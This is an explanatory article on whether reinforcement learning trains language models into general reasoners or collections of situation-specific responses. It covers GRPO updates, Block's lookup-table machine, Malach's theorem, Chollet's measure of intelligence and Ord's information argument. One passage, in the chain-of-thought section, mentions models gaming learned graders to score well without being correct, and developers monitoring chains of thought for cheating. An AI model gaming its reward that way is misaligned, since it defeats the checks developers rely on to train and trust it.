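# Whether Reinforcement Learning Makes Language Models General Reasoners or Collections of Situation-Specific Responses

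## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Large language models are programs that write text, and developers now train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model methods of reasoning that work on new problems or a very large collection of responses that each work only in situations similar to those it trained on. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, describe a model that solved about 90% of puzzles of the type it had trained on but only 6% of an altered type.

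Each puzzle gives the code of a short function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output string, and asks for several inputs that produce it. In the training puzzles, the input and output have the same length. In the altered puzzles, the output is one digit longer or shorter than the input. A sample altered puzzle also has a nine-digit output and asks for three inputs, whereas the training puzzles have outputs of four to six digits and ask for two inputs, so the length rule was not the only change. The model worked backwards from the code in 85% of its answers to familiar puzzles, but in only 48% of its answers to altered ones. In its other answers to the altered puzzles, it guessed whole strings and tested them, often until it hit its length limit. Adding a second kind of puzzle to the training restored much of the lost accuracy, so the loss depended at least partly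 on the mix of training tasks.

### Tokens, pretraining and the base model

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Beam, a model from Reflection whose parameters anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

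Most of these probabilities come from pretraining. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that came next. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, roughly 40% from web pages, 35% from code and 24% from science, engineering and mathematics.

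The result is a base model, which continues text. Because its training text includes proofs, worked exercises and commented programs, it can already solve some problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that at the start of reinforcement learning, its model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, with a single attempt at each. By the end, it solved 77.9%.

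### The policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. For a language model, s is the prompt plus every token written so far, and a is the next token. The model's next-token probabilities are therefore already a policy, and reinforcement learning only has to adjust them. The same parameters compute π(a|s) for every s, so an update made on one problem also changes the probabilities on others and can make the model better or worse at them.

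Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, spell out the formal version and object to it. In chess, the opponent replies to each move. When a model writes a solution, nothing happens between tokens except that the text grows, and the reward comes only at the end. One can just as well treat the question as the only situation and the whole answer as a single action. *Lecture 3*, on the mathematics of the method, points out that many implementations do this.

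Both descriptions are correct, but they give "a response for each situation" different meanings. If the situation is the question, the phrase sounds like one memorised answer per question. If the situation is all the text so far, a long solution consists of thousands of small choices, most of them in contexts that never occurred in training. The single-action description also fits less well when the model uses tools, because a search engine or a command line returns new text in the middle of the task.

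### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score the model's responses by checking the answers. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code on test cases. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model that has learned human preferences scores the responses.

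The update that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization or GRPO, starts by sampling several answers to the same question. (The rewards in that first version still came from a learned model; *DeepSeek-R1* put rules in its place.) Suppose the model writes four answers to the prime-number question and one is right. The checking program gives that one a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the group average is 0.25. The update then computes an advantage for each answer:

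advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 75 (leaves out 2) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 86 (counts 9 as a prime) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The training software finds the small change in the parameters that would make each token more probable in its context, multiplies that change by the advantage, and adds everything up. In symbols, the step follows the average over the answers of

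A · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where A is the answer's advantage, the sum runs over its tokens, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of token aₜ fastest. The tokens of the correct answer get a push upward and those of the wrong answers a push downward. Most versions also limit how far one update can move a probability; Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, illustrates this with a cap at 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. Then the cycle starts again with fresh samples from the changed model. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step with 16 answers to each, and ran 10,400 steps.

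A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare in its group. If exactly one answer in a group of G is correct, its advantage is √(G−1), which is 1.73 for four answers and 3.87 for sixteen. A group in which all the answers are right, or all are wrong, provides no training signal because every reward equals the average. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time. Partly for this reason, Reflection's team cut a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million. The method can reinforce only what the model happens to write, which is why researchers argue over pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

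The update also assigns credit crudely. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, and the update applies it equally to every token. The answer "78" may list all eight primes correctly and include 1 by mistake, but the update lowers the probability of the correct tokens along with the 1. Comparing answers within the group partly corrects this. If all four answers open with the same sentence, that sentence receives +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which sums to zero, so only the tokens after the answers diverge receive a net update. (The cancellation is exact only if the update does not also weight answers by their length.) Pang and Wang prove more generally that, with large groups, the expected update credits each token in proportion to how much it changes the probability of ending up correct. A token that lowers the model's chance of success from 25% to almost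 zero counts as about −0.25, wherever it appears in the answer.

Samineni and colleagues start from the same even split but conclude, more skeptically, that reinforcement learning may only be refining what the model learned in pretraining. They show that GRPO, under its usual simplifying assumptions, reduces to a form of imitation in which the model samples answers, a checker sorts them, and training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. On grade-school word problems and a number puzzle, this simpler procedure did about as well as GRPO. The equivalence seems sound, but imitating its own successes also leads a model to favour, on average, the steps that produce success. The form of the update therefore doesn't settle whether those steps amount to a method or to a habit that fits one kind of problem.

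### The chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. In the prime-number example, it would be the list of primes and the running sum. The checking program tests only the final number, but the chain's tokens are part of the same sampled answer, so they receive the same advantage. A line of working becomes more likely because answers that contain it tend to be correct.

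The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the working was inside the designated markers. The content of the working was not rewarded. During training, responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and came to include more checking and more second attempts. DeepSeek interpreted this as the model finding better strategies. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in length mainly to the update dividing by the length of the answer, which gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Length alone is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning, and the model's improvement on AIME is much better evidence that something useful changed.

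Developers could grade the reasoning itself, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that scores every step. This requires a learned grader, and DeepSeek later avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because, during long training runs, models tend to find outputs that score well without being correct. When the steps aren't graded, faulty reasoning earns full credit whenever it reaches the right answer. Reflection's team monitored Beam's chains of thought for signs of cheating but applied no direct training pressure to them, although Beam's reward did penalize length.

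### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and transfer

A test is in-distribution if its tasks come from the same range as the training tasks. Pang and Wang's 90% result was in-distribution because the six test functions, though absent from training, combined digits in similar ways, and the output length and the number of inputs to find were unchanged. A test is out-of-distribution if its tasks fall outside that range, as the puzzles with altered lengths did. Accuracy depends on how far outside the range the tasks fall. It stayed above 80% when Pang and Wang changed only the number of inputs requested, from two to between three and six.

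Transfer is improvement on tasks that were not part of the training, caused by training on others. For example, the first 83% of Beam's reinforcement learning included no searching or browsing tasks, yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. *Beam Model Technical Report* presents this as evidence of generalization. It probably is, but Beam had imitated sample solutions from every training domain, including web search, before reinforcement learning began, so the later training may have sharpened a skill it already had.

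The term "out-of-distribution" presents the same difficulty, because it always refers to a particular body of training data. *DeepSeekMath* counts Chinese mathematics tests as out-of-domain because its reinforcement learning used only questions related to two English collections. The model's score on one of those tests rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, but it had been trained on Chinese school problems in the preceding stage. The training data relevant to the larger dispute is everything the model has learned from, including pretraining data, and for most models nobody outside the developer can inspect all of it.

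### How current training combines the pieces

Most current models go through supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and RLVR. In this stage, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token, much as in pretraining but on selected examples. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often alternate. DeepSeek produced its finished R1 model by fine-tuning on several thousand examples, applying reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a selection of model-written answers and other material, and applying reinforcement learning again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds the same basic sequence in the reports on the Qwen3 models.

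The other main part of training is distillation, or copying from other models. In its simplest form, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one's written reasoning from about ten thousand to more than a million examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek made small reasoning models this way without applying RLVR to them. In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text and a teacher model corrects it, as *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. Several developers now use this method to combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek trains separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, then uses them all to teach a single model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve such teachers.

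This makes it hard to attribute any one ability of a finished model to reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence comes from comparing a model before and after RLVR with everything else held fixed, and outsiders can do that only when the developer releases the intermediate versions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their full recipes. Of the 26 reasoning-model reports from 2025 that Lambert tabulates, 16 came without open training data. Much of the controlled evidence therefore comes from small open models, such as the seven-billion-parameter one in Pang and Wang's experiment. Outsiders often cannot tell which tasks were in the training set for the strongest systems.

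## What counts as lookup and what counts as general reasoning

Critics of language models often call them lookup tables. Strictly, a lookup table is a stored list that pairs each input with its output and does no other computation. Philosophers debated what such a table could achieve decades before large language models existed, and their arguments help separate the several claims people now make when they use the term.

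### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by consulting a list. He was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. Under that definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types.

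People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a team of programmers writing down every such conversation in which one side's remarks make sense, and a machine that stores the list. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It always has a reply, because the programmers have provided for every possible message. Yet Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

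Block concluded that intelligence depends on the process behind behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, but he didn't say which processes would be enough. He wrote that his machine lacks a certain "richness", which perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. His argument needed only one clear case without that richness, so it is little help in judging systems that store some things and compute others.

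One reply is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's own estimate, 10^15 sentences of 20 words make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, so there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, asked how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of physics. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) reports the answer as a few seconds at most. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the lookup table a fantasy, as quoted in Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett treats the Turing test as a scientific instrument that detects thinking through its effects, and an instrument can be trustworthy even if some impossible object would fool it.

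Block accepted that the machine might be impossible but argued that a definition has to hold in every logically possible case. That seems right about definitions, but it leaves the practical question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that ruling out the complete table doesn't rule out other ways of imitating intelligence. Block had one in mind, a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks".

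McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a complete table for 50 exchanges has about 10^17,500 entries, and doubts that any short list of tricks would shrink it noticeably. Anyone who found a compact program that could pass would have solved hard problems about language and knowledge, so it would be unfair to call their methods "tricks".

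McDermott also disputes the assumption that a table must be stupid. Suppose a program accurately models an ordinary person's mind and converses in a loop, reading each message, updating its beliefs and replying. Programmers sometimes speed up a loop by unrolling it, which means writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the test lasts an hour, someone with unlimited storage could unroll this program completely into Block's table, a vast tree of "if the judge types this, print that". Every step of the conversion preserves the program's replies, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence would disappear. On his argument, the table would be an intelligent program that can converse for only an hour.

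For language models, the table's one-hour limit matters more than the verdict on whether it is intelligent. No test within the hour could distinguish the table from the original program, but any longer test would do so immediately, because the program would keep talking after the table had run out of replies.

Yudkowsky's essay is about consciousness, but its question about where the lookup table came from also applies here. A table would be extremely unlikely to match a person's replies by chance, so something must have selected its entries, most likely a mind or a working model of one. Talking to the table is then like talking to somebody over a mobile phone. Language models could be described the same way, since their training text came mostly from people, but the origin of an ability doesn't show how broadly it applies. Students also learn from other people, and Block allowed that a machine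 with general mechanisms for learning and problem solving would have its own intelligence, whoever built it.

### Why no language model is a literal table

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 100 tokens is

50,000^100 = (5 × 10^4)^100 ≈ 10^470

while a very large model has roughly 10^12 parameters. Most of those prompts are gibberish, so the comparison is a little unfair. A fairer one borrows Block's figure of 10^15 sensible sentences of 20 words. A prompt of 100 tokens holds about four of them, which leaves some 10^60 prompts that make sense, or 10^48 for every parameter. The training text doesn't come close to covering them either. Beam's pretraining text contains at most 2.4 × 10^13 different contexts, one for each token.

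A language model still assigns probabilities to the next token after each of these prompts, so it must compute them from something much smaller than a list of the prompts. It can reproduce some texts word for word, such as the opening of a famous novel, but exact storage can account for only a tiny share of the prompts it handles.

This counting argument is easy to overrate. It rules out a table with one row per prompt, but it doesn't show whether a model answers well on prompts that nobody stored. A system that answered each new question by copying the answer to the most similar old one would also need far fewer than 10^60 rows, and it would often be wrong. The opposite mistake is just as common. *Against LLM reductionism* objects that calling models "just" massive lookup tables assumes, without argument, that they cannot handle data unlike their training data. Cunningham argues in *The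 Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) that models succeed only at tasks sufficiently similar to ones in their training data, which is a claim about similarity and not about a literal list.

### A scale from stored answers to general methods

The dispute is at least as old as Descartes, who held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no machine could have enough separate organs to act in all the contingencies of life as reason enables people to. He contrasted many special-purpose parts with one general capacity. Several kinds of system fall between the two, and the sum 478 + 356 is enough to distinguish them.

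| Kind of system | What it does with 478 + 356 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Returns 834 if this exact sum is on its list | On every sum that is missing from the list |
| Nearest-match answers | Finds 478 + 355 on its list and returns 833 | Wherever similar questions have different answers |
| Procedures chosen by situation | Recognizes a three-digit sum and runs its method for three-digit sums | On longer numbers, or when the wording triggers the wrong method |
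| Procedures that combine | Adds column by column, and can pass the result to another procedure, such as one that works out a discount | On problems that need a step it doesn't have |
| Methods that build new procedures | If told that the numbers are in base 9, works out how carrying must change and returns 845 | On problems where finding a method takes too long |

Variables make the largest difference between the top of this list and the rest. In McDermott's example, a judge gives the name Pradeep and warns that a question about it will follow. A complete table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, for Fred and for every other name. A program that stores the name in a variable and fetches it later needs only one branch for all of them. That branch is a rule with a gap for the name, so it also works for names that no programmer considered.

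A conditional lookup collection is a large set of learned rules of the form "in this kind of situation, respond in this way", each reliable only in situations similar to those it was learned from. The responses are mainly procedures, and the collection selects among them by something like nearest match to the situation. It can therefore fail by running the right procedure badly or by running the wrong one. Pang and Wang's model seems to have failed partly in the second way, since it still worked backwards on some of the altered puzzles but guessed on others.

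A general reasoner is a system whose methods work on problems unlike those it was trained on, with moderate extra data or effort. It must be able to combine procedures in ways it didn't practice in training, and to build new ones when a problem is strange enough. These descriptions apply to one ability at a time. The same person can recite the multiplication tables, follow a memorized recipe and invent a proof, and we have no reason to expect a language model to be equally general in all its abilities either.

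### Adding numbers with 200 rows

A table that listed the sum of every pair of 20-digit numbers would need 10^20 × 10^20 = 10^40 rows. Schoolchildren manage with far fewer. Each row of their table pairs two digits and an incoming carry (0 or 1) with the digit to write down and the carry to pass on, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows. For 478 + 356, they work from right to left:

| Column | Row consulted | Digit to write | Carry to pass on |
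|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8, 6, carry 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7, 5, carry 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 3, carry 1 | 8 | 0 |

Three lookups give 834, twenty add two 20-digit numbers, and a million add numbers with a million digits. The table has 200 rows however long the numbers are. The method also needs somewhere to keep the carry, a rule for moving one column to the left, and a rule for stopping when the digits run out.

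Every step of this method is a lookup, but the method is completely general within its subject. The same is true of computers. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the new state for one combination of current state and tape symbol. By applying the right table repeatedly, the machine can carry out any algorithm. A system that only does lookup can therefore still reason generally if it can chain its steps and keep intermediate results.

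Language models can write down intermediate results and read them back, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that adds two long numbers, for example, can write out the carries in its chain of thought and use them in later steps. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach proved that even linear next-token predictors can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if they are trained on examples that show the intermediate steps. These predictors are much simpler than real language models: they score each candidate token by a weighted sum of features of the text so far. A weak predictor can compensate by writing more intermediate tokens. Malach called the number of these tokens that a predictor needs in order to learn a given function its length complexity.

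Malach's theorem answers one objection to language models by showing that a device which only predicts the next token can carry out a real algorithm. It doesn't show that actual models have learned general methods. First, it assumes training examples with suitable intermediate steps written out. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation can supply such examples for some tasks, but RLVR has to rely on steps that the model happens to produce. Second, the theorem treats one function at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that a predictor that has learned addition from worked additions can subtract. The theorem may even be a reason not to treat algorithmic skill as a sign of intelligence, since it shows that a simple device can have that skill.

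Small errors also compound when a system chains lookups. If it picks the right row 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it adds two 20-digit numbers correctly in about 82% of cases (0.99^20) and two 200-digit numbers in about 13% (0.99^200). A system with a general method will therefore often fail on long problems unless it can notice and repair its mistakes, so such failures don't prove that a model lacks the method.

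Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found signs of both storage and chaining when GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers, in which every letter of a word had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If the model relied only on familiarity, it should do best on shifts that are common in online text, above all a shift of 13. If it worked letter by letter, it should do best on small shifts, which take fewer steps. Accuracy peaked at 13 and was also higher for shifts that needed fewer steps. The researchers described the second pattern as noisy reasoning. A skeptic can answer that the model has only learned a rule for moving a letter one place and can apply it a limited number of times in a row. The two descriptions are similar, because people also add by repeating a small rule. They differ over how many times the model can repeat the rule and whether it can use the rule for anything else.

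### Models as collections of circuits

In one version of the lookup picture, a language model is an enormous collection of circuits that can be chained together. A circuit is a small piece of the network's computation that turns one kind of input into one kind of output. Each circuit is shallow, because a model with around a hundred layers can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. The circuits share parameters, so a model can hold many more of them than it could if each had its own. One circuit's output, once written into the text, can serve as another's input, and later circuits can correct earlier mistakes. Another shallow process selects which circuit to use, based on features of the problem that are quick to compute.

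This would explain how a system could be very capable without doing much planning. If it is right, a model facing a hard problem should try one familiar strategy after another and rarely use the details of a failed attempt to design a new strategy. Pang and Wang's model fits this description when it falls back on guessing, but it is a single small model tested on one kind of puzzle.

Long chains of thought are the main difficulty for the circuit account. The limit on depth applies to each token separately, so a chain of thousands of tokens allows thousands of rounds of computation, each building on the last. If the circuits combine freely, enough rounds might produce everything people mean by general reasoning. The account would then describe how models reason without implying that their reasoning is limited.

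Tokens are only a partial bottleneck in a language model's reasoning. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, but later positions in the text can also read the network's internal states at earlier positions, which carry much more. However, each layer can read only what lower layers have computed, so any result that needs more steps than there are layers has to pass through the written tokens at some point. That probably makes some kinds of search awkward. People also have a narrow short-term memory, and they get around it by writing things down.

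A more serious objection is that the account could fit any behaviour. Every digital computer consists of logic gates, each of which is a tiny lookup table with two or four rows, yet computers can run general algorithms. With no limit on their number or how they connect, circuits can produce any behaviour. The account makes predictions only with added restrictions, for example that each circuit passes its results to only a few others, or that most circuits serve only one kind of text. Researchers can look for such restrictions inside a model, but until they find them, describing the model as a collection of circuits gives no reason to expect it to fail on new problems.

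### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction in people between crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar problems. Vocabulary tests mostly measure the first, and puzzles with abstract shapes are meant to measure the second. In a moderate version of the lookup picture, training gives language models a lot of crystallized intelligence and comparatively little fluid intelligence. A model could then do very well on a school-leaving exam but be mediocre at work for which it has seen few examples. Someone who judged it as they would judge a person with the same exam result would overestimate it.

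Lookup and general reasoning are two ends of a spectrum. At one end are rules that hold only for particular phrases, and at the other is the ability to invent tools and concepts for situations nobody has met before. Most useful skills lie in between. Long division, for example, is a crystallized skill for anyone who learned it at school, but it still works on numbers nobody has ever divided. Training can also crystallize habits for dealing with novelty, such as trying a small case first, checking a result by a second method, or exploring an unfamiliar program before changing it. So even if reinforcement learning teaches only crystallized skills, they could include widely useful methods.

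François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), put the emphasis on learning. An impressive skill proves little by itself, he argued, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

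The numerator is large when the task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. The denominator counts the system's prior knowledge and the examples it needed to learn the task. Suppose two systems reach the same accuracy at base-9 addition, one after five worked examples and the other after 50,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this efficiency.

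The formula is clear but hard to apply. Nobody knows how to measure the prior knowledge of a model that has read trillions of tokens, and the result depends heavily on when one starts counting the model's experience. Language models look very inefficient if the count starts at the beginning of pretraining, since they read far more text than any person could. If it starts when a finished model first sees a new task, the model may need only a few examples in the prompt. The first count is relevant to whether the training method produces efficient learning. The second is more relevant to whether a trained model is a general reasoner, provided that the task really is new to it.

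Block considered an earlier proposal to define intelligence partly by the resources it uses. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. Block replied that some version of the table machine might qualify if it is enough to postpone the explosion for as long as necessary, and that human beings might fail if intelligence requires avoiding it altogether. A definition that requires only moderate use of resources avoids both problems by making generality a matter of degree, but it leaves no exact point at which a lookup collection becomes a general reasoner.

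### A chess master, a drilled student and a technician

Chess masters rely heavily on stored patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, a master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner did, but when the pieces stood at random, the master lost almost all of that advantage. Much of a master's skill is therefore crystallized, and some of it resembles lookup. But masters also calculate lines of moves that have never occurred before, using the patterns as steps in a longer procedure. One could test how general the skill is by changing the rules so that controlling the centre became a disadvantage, and counting the games a master needed to adjust. A master who played well again after ten games would have shown an ability to adapt to new rules, which wins at ordinary chess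 cannot demonstrate.

Block describes a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at the same time and copies each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant, but even a win wouldn't show that he is good at chess, because he only needs to know how to move the pieces. He resembles a model that has seen the test questions and their answers, since both rely on someone else's reasoning.

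A student who has practised forty types of problem for one exam recognizes each type from its wording and applies the method that goes with it. She can solve problems with new numbers, so she has learned more than stored answers, and she may score as high in the exam as a classmate who understands the subject. The two are more likely to differ on a question that combines two types or whose wording suggests the wrong type, and in how many examples they need to learn a forty-first type. The drilled student is the closest human counterpart to a conditional lookup collection. Such a collection can be very useful, because her lack of general understanding does her no harm if the forty types cover every problem she will ever meet in that subject.

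A person who works from a manual is harder to judge, because the ability is divided between the person and the book. Block mentions someone who has memorized sensible replies in Chinese but understands only English. Other philosophers have argued that someone who can find a square root only by looking it up doesn't fully understand what a square root is, and that Block's machine is in the same position. McDermott considers this argument a fallacy when applied to computers, because people who make it pick out one part of the machine, imagine a person doing that part's job, and then attribute that person's ignorance to the whole machine. Someone who follows the 200-row table without knowing what addition is for still produces correct sums, and the person and the table together can add.

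It is therefore better to judge the whole system by how it handles situations its stored procedures don't cover. Suppose a repair technician has a manual that gives a procedure for each fault code. As long as the machine shows a listed code, the technician and the manual together are a set of procedures chosen by situation. When an unlisted fault appears, one technician stops work, while another studies the wiring diagram, tests the parts one at a time, finds the cause and adds the repair to the manual. The second technician has a general method, and the hours spent on the repair are a fair measure of how good it is. After that, either technician can fix the fault by looking it up, so testing them on it no longer shows which one has the general method.

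## The argument that training produces situation-specific responses

The case for the lookup picture is spread over essays, forum threads and an unfinished draft, and no one author makes all of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Reward changes a model's behaviour only in situations that occur in training.
2. Each reward carries very little information.
3. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, adopts whatever raises the reward from where the model currently stands, and that need not be a general method.
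4. Developers build training environments for a very large number of valued tasks.
5. A system with such wide coverage looks generally intelligent to users and on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

The conclusion is that reinforcement learning gives a model a conditional lookup collection.

### Situations that training never reaches

An update on an algebra problem also changes how the model handles chemistry, because both use the same parameters, so the first premise is false if taken literally. The defensible version is that training corrects harmful changes only on the tasks it includes. If an update makes the model worse at one of those tasks, the reward falls and later updates reverse the change. Behaviour on other tasks shifts as a side effect, and nothing reverses those shifts when they are harmful.

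How much this matters depends on what counts as a new situation. Someone asked to picture a cello sinking into a swimming pool of custard can say at once whether it would make a loud splash, though probably nobody has pictured the scene before. Language models can answer such questions too, so new combinations of familiar things are a poor test. Problems that depend on concepts absent from the training data are harder, and so are problems on a scale that training never included.

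Task length is one example of scale. People now give agents projects that last for days, and a model whose longest training task took a few hours has never had to learn from its own mistakes over several days. Some commentators think this gap largely explains why agents lose their way on long projects. Others reply that students who had done only hard, varied one-day assignments would struggle at first with a year-long project and then work out how to do it. Experience with students' first long essays may cast doubt on this, and people who run research projects well have usually run a few before. Both sides accept that people need very few examples of a long task. They disagree about how far skills learned on short tasks carry over, and the first premise doesn't settle that.

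### How much a reward reveals

The philosopher Toby Ord quantified the second premise in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In pretraining, every token provides some information, whereas in RLVR the model receives a single result for a whole answer.

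| Stage of training | Most information available per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the very start | about 16 bits |
| Pretraining, once the model knows how common each token is | about 11 bits |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
| RLVR with answers of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| RLVR with tasks of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

The pretraining figure falls because the model soon predicts most tokens fairly well, so the actual token is rarely very surprising. Ord checked the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, assuming that its parameters can store about 3 × 10^13 bits and that it was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, although the check assumes that a network can use every bit of every parameter.

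Ord chose 10,000 tokens as the length of a response to a long mathematics problem because DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 on a typical AIME problem and a later version wrote about 23,000. He guesses a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or more. On these estimates, pretraining offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as RLVR on long mathematics problems, and about 3 million times as much as RLVR on the longest tasks.

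Even one bit per answer is a maximum. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10%, and 0.08 when it is either 1% or 99%. Training therefore reveals very little when a task is almost hopeless, and also when a developer wants to turn a skill that usually works into one that practically never fails.

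Ord infers that reinforcement learning will make models very good at the tasks developers choose, without the breadth that pretraining gave them. He cites the game-playing agents of the 2010s. DeepMind hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn others faster, but training on one game usually made the next one harder to learn. The company ended up with a general method for training specialised agents. Its Go program beat every human player but couldn't have played noughts and crosses. Ord also expects fewer surprises like those that followed GPT-3 and GPT-4, when the public kept finding abilities the developers hadn't known about.

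He offers this as a hypothesis, with caveats. The figures are upper bounds, so they don't show how much a model actually learns from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the bound for reinforcement learning. Bits also differ in value, since it nearly always matters whether an attempt succeeded, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, centres on that last point. Millidge at first agreed with Ord but couldn't reconcile the argument with how fast reinforcement learning works. A few hundred or a few thousand steps often take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly, and even ten steps can bring a clear gain, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. Millidge argues that most of the information in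 pretraining, such as which of two synonyms a writer preferred, is irrelevant to succeeding at the task, while the one bit in a reward is about success.

Part of Millidge's evidence is open to question. The post reports that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning provides a signal at every token. Samineni and colleagues found that a similar procedure worked about as well as reinforcement learning on two simple kinds of task. Their procedure also made wrong answers less likely, which may explain why the results differ.

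The DeepSeek run described earlier raised the model's accuracy on AIME about fivefold with little information from the right-or-wrong results. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers in all, so those results carried at most 5.3 million bits. That is about two-thirds of a megabyte, roughly the size of one novel in plain text.

So few bits could not specify a huge store of detailed new responses. If each rule took 1,000 bits, the whole run could have taught at most 5,300 rules. Strengthening a habit the model already has can take far fewer bits. Picking out one habit from a thousand, such as checking a solution by substituting it back into the equation, takes about ten. The scarcity of information therefore counts against the idea that reinforcement learning writes a large table of responses from scratch. Ord's inference from few bits to narrow skills holds only if each skill requires its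 own bits, which is the point in dispute. The numbers are also consistent with pretraining having already filled the table and the rewards changing only which entries the model uses.

The Hacker News commenter bogtog suggests that a weak signal may even help. Suppose an answer involves 100 small decisions out of 1,000 that the model could make. The answer's result nudges all 100, whether or not each one helped. But each decision appears in about one answer in ten, in many different contexts, so the nudges add up only for decisions that help in most of those contexts. This seems right, although the contexts are only as varied as the training tasks.

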